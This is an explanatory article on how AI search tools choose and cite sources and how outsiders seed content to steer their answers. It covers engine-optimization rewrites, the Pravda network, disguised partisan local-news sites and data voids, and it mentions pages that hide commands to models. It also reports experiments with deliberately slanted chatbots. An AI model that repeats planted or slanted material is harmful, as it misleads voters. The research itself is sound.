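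These citation habits suit different questions. A campaign site is good evidence of what a candidate promises but a poor source on the candidate's record. A voter who gets mostly polls may learn who is ahead but not what either candidate would do.

Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. Miyazaki and Thompson did not isolate the cause, but every step probably contributes. Different queries and different indexes produce different pages. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the ordinary results of Google and Bing for 100 queries and found an average similarity of only 0.14, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical lists).

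Some of the difference between systems is due to chance. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice on Gemini, an average of only 46% of the pages that appeared in either run appeared in both. That is still far more overlap than Miyazaki and Thompson found between systems, so most of the difference probably comes from how the systems search and choose pages.

### How concentrated are the citations?

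Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied 366,087 citations from a website where people put their own questions to two AI search tools and chose the better answer. The data cover 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between March and May 2025. The table describes only the 9% of citations that were to news outlets.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
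| Share going to the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Number of outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Share going to left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Share going to right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

OpenAI's models relied most on a few outlets. Reuters received 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. Perplexity's most-cited outlet, the BBC, received 3.2%.

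The Gini index measures how unequally a tool spreads its citations over the sites it cites. For U sites, where site i has xᵢ citations and the average is x̄,

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2U²x̄)

A tool that cites every site equally often scores 0, and a score near 1 means a few sites receive nearly all the citations. Suppose a tool cites four newspapers five times each. The differences between their citation counts are all zero, so G is 0. If it also cites four small blogs once each, the average falls to 3 citations per site. Each newspaper differs from each blog by 4, and the formula counts these 16 pairs in both orders, so the sum is 128. G is therefore 128 / (2 × 64 × 3), or about 0.33.

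The Gini index rose even though the tool now cites twice as many sites. Similarly, Perplexity has a higher Gini index than Google in the table, although its top 20 outlets receive a smaller share of citations. Its index is higher because it cites many outlets only once or twice, which makes the distribution more unequal. A high Gini index therefore doesn't prove that a tool ignores small outlets.

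Yang classified outlets by who shares their articles, using the Twitter accounts of more than 1.5 million people matched to voter registration records. An outlet is left-leaning if mainly Democrats share it, so the measure describes the outlet's audience rather than the content of the cited article. Most of the cited outlets were in the centre, but those on the left far outnumbered those on the right. Between 90% and 96% of the news sources were rated high in quality, depending on the company.

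Earlier audits found that Google's ordinary search results also lean left, so the lean is not specific to AI. Users' choices are unlikely to correct it. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the politics nor the quality of the outlets had a significant effect on which answer users preferred.

### Do AI tools cite less popular sites?

Two comparisons with ordinary search engines found that AI tools often cite less popular sites, although Yang's results suggest that they favour well-known sources. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries on six AI tools and on the ordinary versions of Google and Bing. Most queries were trending topics from summer 2025 or related questions, and the most common subjects were entertainment, society and sport.

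The AI tools cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while the ordinary engines listed 10.3 on the first page. Grok gave no citations in 82% of its answers, and Gemini gave none in 38%. Of all the sites that appeared, 37% came up only in the AI tools and 38% in both kinds of search. Six tools have more chances than two to find a site that appears nowhere else, so these percentages probably exaggerate how unusual any one tool's choices are.

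To measure popularity, Zhang and colleagues used the Tranco list, which ranks websites by traffic, with 1 as the most visited. The median rank was 746 for Google's results and 713 for ChatGPT's citations. The other five AI tools had medians from 1,362 (Perplexity) to 3,912 (Copilot), so they cited less popular sites than Google returned. Bing's median was 2,412, so ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode all cited more popular sites than Bing returned. About half of the cited sites were missing from the list, so the medians leave out the least visited ones.

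Grossman and colleagues held more things constant. In December 2025, they ran 11,500 queries and compared three Google products: ordinary search results, the AI Overviews shown above them, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model. An AI Overview appeared for 51.5% of the queries that came from a representative sample of real searches. The researchers measured overlap as

J = pages in both lists / pages in either list

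Google's AI Overviews cited mostly different pages from its ordinary search results and from Gemini, although each returned about nine. The average overlap, which is the number of shared pages divided by the number of distinct pages across both lists, was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. For comparison, two lists of nine pages that share three have an overlap of 3/15, or 0.2.

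The 1,000 most popular websites supplied 37.8% of the sources in Google's ordinary results, 36.5% in AI Overviews and 27.9% in Gemini. The difference was larger for the top source, which came from one of those websites in 52.7%, 40.0% and 32.6% of cases, respectively. However, AI Overviews cited some very popular sites, including YouTube and other Google-owned sites, more often than the ordinary results did.

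An AI search tool can cite a few sites repeatedly while taking most of its citations from sites it rarely uses. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) found this pattern in *Synthetic Sources?*, where they put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of the citations, while 59.1% of the sites were cited only once.

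The studies also count different things. Yang measured only news, where a few agencies supply much of the reporting, and did not compare the AI tools with an ordinary search engine. Zhang and colleagues counted every kind of site and found that all six AI tools had a lower Gini index than Google and Bing, meaning their citations were spread more evenly. Only Grok and Gemini differed significantly from both search engines, and ChatGPT differed significantly only from Google. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI tools spread their citations unequally, but not that they generally do so more than ordinary search engines.

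All these figures describe particular products at particular times. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reports that ChatGPT's citations to some major publishers fell by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. Results also depend on how researchers collect answers. Some use the API, which lets other software query a model, because it is quicker than typing into the public website. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, describes a test in which the API cited the same sites as ChatGPT more often than it cited the same pages. Audits that use the API are therefore better evidence of which outlets a tool favours than of which articles its users see.

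### Official sites and local news

Among the 25 sites cited most often in Allaham and Diakopoulos's study, government sites received a third of the citations. But Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than Google's ordinary results to use government and educational sites. These findings are compatible, because official sites can be common in AI answers and even more common in ordinary search results. The two studies also used different questions, and many of those in Grossman and colleagues' study were about shopping and local services.

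Waugh (2026), in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, reports on research in which tools including ChatGPT and Gemini often bypassed local publishers when answering local questions, even on subjects such as crime and the local council. A council's own page is a sufficient source for the date of a meeting, but not for why the council cut a bus route.

States United's *AI and Elections* describes tests from late 2025 and early 2026 in which AI tools became more accurate over time but did not consistently direct voters to their state's election website. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that partisan sites made to look like local newspapers appeared in about half of ChatGPT's answers in one test.

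### Licences, blocks and paywalls

Some differences between tools come from what publishers allow. IPPR, a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four tools and examined more than 2,500 links for *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026). ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its answers and never used the BBC, Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet. The Telegraph appeared in 4% of the answers and the Daily Mail in none. The Guardian licenses its articles to OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to stop AI companies from accessing its content.

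The Guardian's licensing deal with OpenAI can't fully explain its position, because Gemini, which the deal doesn't cover, also used the Guardian in 53% of answers. The block is a better explanation for the BBC's absence. Gemini never used the BBC, although Google's AI Overviews did in 52.5% of answers. Publishers can block Google-Extended in their robots.txt file, which keeps their pages out of Gemini's answers but not out of Google Search or AI Overviews.

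Grossman and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, CNN, Reuters and the New York Times, and all 21 blocked Google-Extended. Gemini may therefore appear to prefer obscure sites partly because popular sites block it. AI Overviews were also less likely than ordinary results to use sites that blocked Google-Extended, even after adjusting for popularity and subject. Google says the block doesn't affect AI Overviews, and the study could not determine the cause of the difference.

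The effect of licences on how often a tool cites a publisher is harder to measure, because AI companies tend to sign deals with outlets that are already prominent. Time magazine has deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity. In Yang's data, it received 3.9% of news citations from OpenAI's models but was not among Perplexity's 20 most-cited outlets. A licence may give a company access to articles without making its tool cite them.

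A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company doesn't guarantee correct citations. For CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center took ten articles from each of 20 publishers in February 2025. They gave eight AI search tools an extract from each article and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. ChatGPT identified only one of the ten San Francisco Chronicle articles, although the newspaper's owner had a deal with OpenAI.

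Copies of articles on other sites make licensing deals and crawler blocks less effective. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of one of its articles on Yahoo News. Perplexity had a deal with the Texas Tribune but still cited an unofficial copy of a Tribune article. When this happens, the publisher loses the credit and any visitors, and the reader may not realise who did the reporting.

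Paywalls do not reliably keep articles out of AI search tools' answers. In the Tow Center's test, Perplexity's free version identified all ten extracts from paywalled National Geographic articles, although the magazine blocked its crawler. The tool may have ignored the block or found the text elsewhere. A tool can even favour an outlet that charges its readers, as Grok did when it relied on the New York Times in 2026. But a voter who follows a link to a paywalled article may be unable to read it and check the answer.

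### Do the cited pages support the answers?

Citation support means that a cited page contains what the answer attributes to it. Researchers usually measure it in two ways:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Suppose the voter receives four statements that need support. The polling hours have a link to the county's page, which confirms them. The cost of the bus tax and the mayor's record have no links. The list of candidates has two links. One goes to the sample ballot, which confirms the list, and the other goes to an old story about roadworks. The citations support two of the four statements, so recall is 50%. Two of the three links support the statements they are attached to, so precision is 67%.

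A developer could raise either figure without helping the reader much. A tool that cited only the polling hours would have perfect precision but would leave its other claims unsupported. One that attached ten links to every sentence might have high recall, but the reader would have to search through them for the right one.

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check the citations of four early AI search engines. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the engines' statements (cited in Seo et al.), and 25% of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied (cited in Grossman et al.).

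In the Tow Center's 2025 test, eight AI search tools had to identify news articles from extracts. The test used only extracts that an ordinary Google search could trace within its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Grok 3 answered 200 of the queries, and 154 of its citations led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times. Few people use a chatbot to identify an extract, so these error rates don't apply directly to everyday questions.

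Later that year, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test closer to normal use. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers.

In a later and much larger check, Seo and colleagues asked ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from 28 online communities where people seek expert advice, and downloaded the cited pages where they could. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared each page with the sentence that cited it, and its ratings agreed well with those of human annotators. Of the 761,495 citations it scored, 30.6% misrepresented the page, usually because the page did not contain the claim. Such claims can have legal consequences, and a court in Munich has already ruled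 on some.

This figure is close to the 25% from 2023, but the two studies used different questions and scoring, so they do not show whether citations have improved. The newer study could retrieve only 58% of the cited pages, and forum pages were often among those missing.

A page that supports a claim can still be a poor source for it. Seo and colleagues used their scores for types of publication to judge 27.1% of the citations unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. These were almost twice as common in high-stakes subjects, including medicine and finance, as in others.

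Models that did well on one test often did badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the page in 42.3%. A Claude Haiku model chose unsuitable sources for 30.1% and misrepresented the page in 12.3%. Newer models have replaced both, but the pattern suggests that the two faults have different causes. Models from the same company had similar scores whatever their size, which suggests that the company's search system affects the scores. A Perplexity model trained to reason before answering misrepresented the page about half as often as the standard version but chose unsuitable sources almost as often. Better models may therefore represent pages more accurately without finding better ones.

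Even a low error rate affects many readers, because one answer can have a dozen citations. A Claude Sonnet model misrepresented the page in 13.1% of its citations and gave 12.7 citations per answer on average. If these errors were independent, the chance of at least one in an answer with 13 citations would be

1 − (1 − 0.131)¹³ ≈ 84%

The actual share of answers with at least one such error was 62.9%. Errors probably cluster in some answers, and many answers have fewer citations. When Seo and colleagues also counted unsuitable sources and pages with the wrong purpose, such as advertising, the share of answers with at least one faulty citation ranged from 71% to 96% across models.

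An answer may give no sign that its citations misrepresent their sources. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. The Anthropic models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately, while the Google and Perplexity models cited marketing blogs, and between 80% and 100% of those two companies' citations misrepresented the page. A reader could discover this only by opening the links. Depending on the model, between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations led to unreachable pages.

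Neither recall nor precision measures whether a claim is true. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner. The AI Overview showed Paul as the winner and cited several pages, but only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained that claim. By the definition above, the post supported the statement, even though the fight had not happened yet.

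### Citing text that AI wrote

Language models wrote some of the cited pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos collected the text of 19,154 pages that the four tools had cited and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classed about 16% of the pages as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

The true share of AI-written pages is probably higher than 16%. In a trial, Pangram correctly recognised all 200 human-written texts but missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages cited, the true share would be about 16/0.69, or 23%. This estimate is rough because the researchers could not confirm that AI had written all 105 articles.

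Only 2.9% of these pages came from the 25 most-cited sites. A tool may therefore be more likely to cite an AI-written page when it finds nothing on a major site, which is a particular risk for subjects that few people write about, such as a small town's election. Reputable news sites also block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, which could add to the problem. No one has yet tested whether blocking leads tools to cite more AI-written pages.

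An AI-written page can be accurate. A bus company might use a chatbot to write up its own timetable and get every departure right. The greater risk is that the page repeats a mistake that models commonly make. If several models learned the same wrong date for the town's election, one could write it into a blog post, and a search tool could then cite that post as evidence for a date its own model was already likely to give.

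## Can outsiders get their own accounts into the answers?

Companies, campaigns and governments have reasons to want chatbots to repeat their version of events. A web page can take months or years to reach a model through its pretraining corpus, but an AI search tool may retrieve it within days. These tools look for pages that match the question, and Wan and colleagues found that models tend to give the answer on the page that matches most closely. A page that closely matches what people are asking therefore has a good chance of shaping the answer, even if the page is poor.

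On most subjects, a new page competes with many others. It has a better chance of being used in an answer when there is a data void, a subject with so few reliable pages that a search returns whatever somebody has published. Our voter's election is one. Suppose a group that opposes the bus tax starts a site called the Town Courier and posts ten articles about the tax, while the only other page that mentions it is the county's sample ballot. If the voter asks a chatbot what the tax would cost, the Courier may be the only source it can cite. Large subjects can have voids too, for example in the hours after an explosion, before reporters have established what happened.

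### Does commercial optimization work?

Businesses have long rewritten their websites to rank higher in search engines. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" for changing a page so that it takes up more of an AI search tool's answer. They presented it as a way to help website owners, who lose visitors when a tool answers the question itself.

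For 10,000 queries, they collected the text of Google's top five results and had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, chosen at random, in nine different ways. GPT-3.5 then wrote answers from the five pages. The main measure was the rewritten page's share of the answer, with early sentences counting for more:

visibility = sum of (words × e^(−position/n)) over sentences that cite the page / the same sum over all sentences

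Here n is the number of sentences. In an answer with four sentences of equal length, a page cited only for the first has a visibility of 35%, and one cited only for the last has 17%.

In an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, the most effective rewrite raised average visibility from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) notes that people often present this result as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. But the experiment gave the page directly to the model, so it could not show whether a search would have found it. The visibility shares also add up to 100%, so a page can gain only if others lose. With one kind of rewrite, the page in fifth place gained 115% and the page in first place lost 30%. Aggarwal and colleagues also reported gains of up to 37% on Perplexity, but they uploaded the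 pages as files, which again skipped the search.

Later studies found much less benefit. Martinez describes one by Puerto and colleagues (2025) that tested 54 combinations of method and subject area. Only three produced a significant improvement, none of them in question answering, and the gains shrank as more competitors optimized their pages. Kim and colleagues (2026) included the search step, using 171,003 documents. Rewriting a page's main text made it about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 search results and cut its final citations by 6%, so a rewrite that makes a page easier to quote can evidently also make it harder to find.

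For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026), Kong, Wang and colleagues invented 80 brands and put six pages online for each, an original and five rewrites by different methods. All six described products with the same specifications at almost the same price. The researchers gave the links to ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini and Grok and asked each tool to rank the pages. If wording made no difference, each page would come first for about 17% of the brands. Pages rewritten with one method, CORE, came first for 76% on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini. The original pages had the worst average position on all three.

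A single business could not count on such a result. Any two of the tools agreed on the best page for only 49% to 66% of the brands, and reversing the order of the links raised CORE's share on ChatGPT from 74% to 94%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read the same text without web access, gave CORE's versions the worst average position. CORE had also used ChatGPT's rankings as feedback while writing the pages. Because the tools received links, this test, too, provides little evidence of whether they would have found the pages unaided. Some of the gains came with a loss of accuracy. Software flagged all 80 descriptions from another of the five methods for figures that the specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention".

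It is even less certain that optimization brings customers. Martinez describes a website that optimized some of its pages. Visits from ChatGPT to those pages rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the other pages also rose 3.5-fold because ChatGPT itself was growing. In another study, ChatGPT recognized the products of 112 start-ups 99% of the time when a question named them, but mentioned them in only 3% of its answers to questions that asked for that kind of product.

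Honest improvement and manipulation both work by changing the text that a model reads. Martinez suggests judging a change by whether the facts stay true, whether readers can verify the evidence, whether the page hides commands to the model, and whether it discloses its commercial purpose. In one experiment, manipulation raised the rate at which a system recommended a fictitious camera from 34% to 59%.

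### The dispute over Russia's Pravda network

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading AI tools repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the tools identified the claims as disinformation in another 48% of the answers, and 18% were inconclusive. Sadeghi and Blachez argue that the network's real audience is AI systems, not human readers. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

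In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report a far lower figure. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, eight times each, and coded the 416 answers by hand. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

The two teams chose their prompts differently. NewsGuard asked about false claims that the network had spread, but did not publish its full set. Alyukov and colleagues saw some of the prompts and describe them as obscure and designed to get around the chatbots' safety filters. They reused five, and added three about false claims that major media had widely debunked and five about details that appeared only in Pravda's stories.

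| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five on details found only in Pravda's stories | 160 | 20 |

Neither set of prompts resembles what people ordinarily ask, and both rates would probably be lower for everyday questions about the war in Ukraine. But the choice of prompts can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 21 false answers in the second study had come from NewsGuard's five prompts, the rate for those prompts would have been 21/160, or 13%. The teams also tested different chatbots and may have scored unclear answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing claims that a chatbot had repeated with claims it had flagged as false, although The Decoder's figures list the two separately. Developers may also have corrected some answers after NewsGuard's report.

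The disagreement is also about causes. NewsGuard attributed the false answers to "grooming", in which the Pravda network floods the web with articles so that AI systems will absorb them. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are subjects on which reputable outlets have published little. They found Pravda citations only on such subjects, and argue that successful grooming would produce citations on all kinds of subjects. They also warn that exaggerating the network's power helps the Kremlin, whose campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets.

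These explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests. A void does no harm until somebody publishes a falsehood in it, and a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, whether or not it targets them. Alyukov and colleagues think Pravda probably does not target them, because it translates pro-Kremlin articles in bulk regardless of what Western media have covered. Most of the false answers in their data also remain unexplained. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link as support, and Gemini gave the most false answers although nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot.

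A one-day test of chatbots with web search also can't rule out that Pravda affects models through their training data, and Waight and colleagues' experiments with Chinese state media make such an effect plausible. Pravda's claims could reach that data through Wikipedia, which most developers train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors regularly used Pravda sites as sources.

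### Partisan sites that look like local news

Before the 2026 midterm elections, NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving 12 American sites that look like local newspapers but have political backers. The sites are evenly split between left-leaning and right-leaning. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, one of these sites was the only source named in the text.

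ChatGPT cited these sites in 17 of 24 answers (70.8%) and Grok in 7 of 24 (29.2%), with the other five chatbots in between. These samples are small, so the order of the chatbots is uncertain. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, which could explain the difference even if the models have no political preference.

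Both parties' allies run such sites. In Alaska's Senate race, American Independent Media was behind the left-leaning Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind the Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a real local newspaper, had to explain that it was not connected to the Alaska Independent. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* found at least six One Nation sites in states with important Senate races and estimated that the group had spent between $198,900 and $274,640 promoting them.

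NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it may gain customers if people worry about what chatbots cite. This isn't evidence that its counts are wrong, but it makes results from other organisations more valuable.

NPR, the American public broadcaster, provided an example in October of outsiders getting their own accounts into ChatGPT's answers. It asked ChatGPT 37 questions about candidates, and 19 of the answers cited a network of sites whose operators NPR could not identify. Bot Mutiny reports that ten of the sites pose as local news outlets, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive House race. The wider network also promotes mostly Democrats, along with some nonpartisan candidates such as judges. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about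 the Michigan Democrat Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first, credited him with the most detailed published plan, and cited the Beacon.

Registration data show that somebody set up the whole network on 15 September, so ChatGPT was citing it within six weeks. The clearest sign of a data void was that ChatGPT cited another site in the network every time for five city council candidates in Michigan whom that site had covered. Elections that small get little other coverage.

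NPR asked each question only once, except for one that it asked five more times after OpenAI had responded to its findings. ChatGPT cited the Beacon all five times, though it did not always rank McCann's plan as the most detailed. Gemini never cited the network, but it declined to answer seven questions. The network's sites were not on the first page of Google's ordinary search results either. At least one had appeared there earlier in October, and Google said it acted after finding that the site broke its rules.

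Most sites in the network were openly partisan and linked to records such as congressional votes. McCann did not reply to NPR, and the Democratic Party's House campaign committee denied involvement. Renée DiResta, who researches influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that campaigns can reasonably adapt their message for chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive.

### Why chatbots did better against foreign propaganda

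A test published two months earlier had much more favourable results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard took 15 recent false claims spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. Six chatbots answered all 30 questions in July 2026, and NPR ran the same questions on four search engines.

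The chatbots corrected the false claim about three-quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, for example, every chatbot rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed it. NPR then compared the chatbots with search engines by counting only the worst failures. An answer counted as a failure if it did not challenge the claim at all, and a first page of search results counted if every relevant link repeated the claim. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's corrected most of the claims, while Bing's usually did not.

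The comparison was lenient on search engines, which passed if they returned a single sound link, even one that few people would have opened. It could be lenient on chatbots too. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that the questions were unlike normal searches and that many of the supposed failures included useful context and links. NewsGuard's involvement is less of a concern here, because a good result for chatbots does not help it sell warnings about them.

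Chatbots can correct foreign propaganda and still cite disguised campaign sites. Whether Ukraine bombed a monastery is a factual question, and reporters had already published the answer. It is partly a matter of judgement whether a candidate has the most detailed plan on affordability, and a site can promote one candidate without making false claims, so even a chatbot that checks facts perfectly would find nothing to correct.

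The foreign claims had also spread widely enough for NewsGuard to write a fact-check of each one, whereas few reporters cover a city council race. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A page's origin is also easier to recognise when others have documented it. ChatGPT traced the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition to Chinese state media, but there was little or nothing for it to find about the Kalamazoo Beacon's background.

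The tests also measured different things. In August NPR judged mainly whether an answer reached the right conclusion, while the election tests counted citations. The chatbots would have looked less impressive in August too if NPR had counted citations, because AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines listed them. The chatbots' advantage in that test came from what they wrote about those pages. In the October test, ChatGPT did worse than Google's ordinary results, which did not list the network.

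None of these tests shows how often an ordinary user sees planted material, because each used questions about the subjects of a known campaign. They do suggest that our voter is safer asking about a famous false story from the war in Ukraine than about the third candidate for mayor.

### Grokipedia as a source

An outsider can also be another AI company. Chatbots have reportedly cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. Unlike the Kalamazoo Beacon, it has a known owner and does not pose as the work of local reporters. But a model can write entries on subjects that no newspaper or volunteer editor has covered, and in such a data void its entry may be the closest match to a user's question.

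As with other AI-written pages, a mistake in an entry can pass from one model to another, so someone who checks an answer by asking both Grok and ChatGPT may get the same mistake twice. A slant could spread the same way. If xAI changed how Grok describes a politician, that could affect what people read in ChatGPT, even if they have never used Grok.

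## Do the answers change what readers believe and check?

A slanted answer or a poor citation does little harm if readers open the links or discount what they read. Researchers have tracked browsing to see how often people open sources, and have run experiments to measure how much AI answers change people's trust and opinions.

### How often do people open the sources?

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 US adults who shared their browsing for March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 18% produced an AI Overview. People clicked a link in the AI Overview on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview. They also stopped browsing altogether more often after visiting pages with an AI Overview (26% of visits) than pages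 without one (16%).

The gap could partly reflect the kind of search. AI Overviews appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, and someone who wants a single fact may have no reason to click. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) adjusted the same data for the wording of the search and each person's habits, and the gap remained. By their coefficients, the odds of a click with an AI Overview were about 50% lower for a two-word search that isn't a question, but only about 20% lower for a ten-word question with a noun and a verb.

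An experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) gives better evidence that AI Overviews cause the drop. Agarwal and Sen had 1,065 Americans use a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension hid AI Overviews and moved the other results up. More than 95% of participants noticed no change or weren't sure. On searches that would normally produce an AI Overview, people made an average of 0.61 clicks to outside websites when it was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, a drop of 38%. AI Overviews also raised the share of these searches without any such click from 54% to 72%. On searches that did not produce an AI Overview, the two groups behaved alike.

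In a later summary with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside AI Overviews received only about 8% of all clicks. The experiment covered desktop computers only, and the effect came almost entirely from AI Overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared.

Clicking fewer links does not always leave readers worse off. If our voter asks when the polls close and the AI Overview gives the right time, the voter doesn't need to open the county's page. Participants were equally satisfied with their searches whether or not they saw AI Overviews, but the researchers did not test whether participants ended up with correct information.

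### Do poor citations still raise trust?

Citations can make an answer look reliable even when nobody opens them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website and rated how much they trusted GPT-4's answers. The researchers randomly gave them no citations, one or five, and for some participants the links came from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations did no better than one. They trusted answers with irrelevant links less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with no links. The differences were small, since the number of citations explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

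Participants checked 9.8% of the answers that had citations, where checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or seeing the addresses may have led them to give lower ratings.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 4,927 Americans rated answers from Google's AI search on nine subjects, including gun control and vaccines. Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. When the researchers replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant link, trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. At the edge of the margin of error, the loss would be about 0.05 points, still less than the gain from adding references.

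Li and Aral changed only one link per answer, so their study does not show how people would react if every link were bad. Changing only one link may be why they found no penalty for irrelevant links, while Ding and colleagues did. Li and Aral also tested colours that marked which passages other web pages did and didn't support. The colours lowered trust by 0.16 points, so people may trust a tool that shows its uncertainty less than one that adds a broken link.

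Users also seem to pay little attention to which outlets an answer cites. Users in Yang's data tended to prefer longer answers, but their choices were not significantly associated with the slant or quality of the news cited. However, the data included so few citations to right-leaning or low-quality outlets that a modest preference could have gone undetected.

### Do deliberately slanted models change opinions?

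The strongest effects on opinion come from models that researchers instructed to take a side. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. Nobody told them the model might be slanted. They exchanged an average of about five messages with it per task.

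In the first task, people learned about obscure political topics. On topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, the conservative model moved people of both parties towards the conservative position. Their odds of a larger shift in that direction were about four times those of people who talked to the neutral model. On topics that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, the liberal model lowered support among people of both parties.

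In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services and could revise their budgets after talking to the model. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

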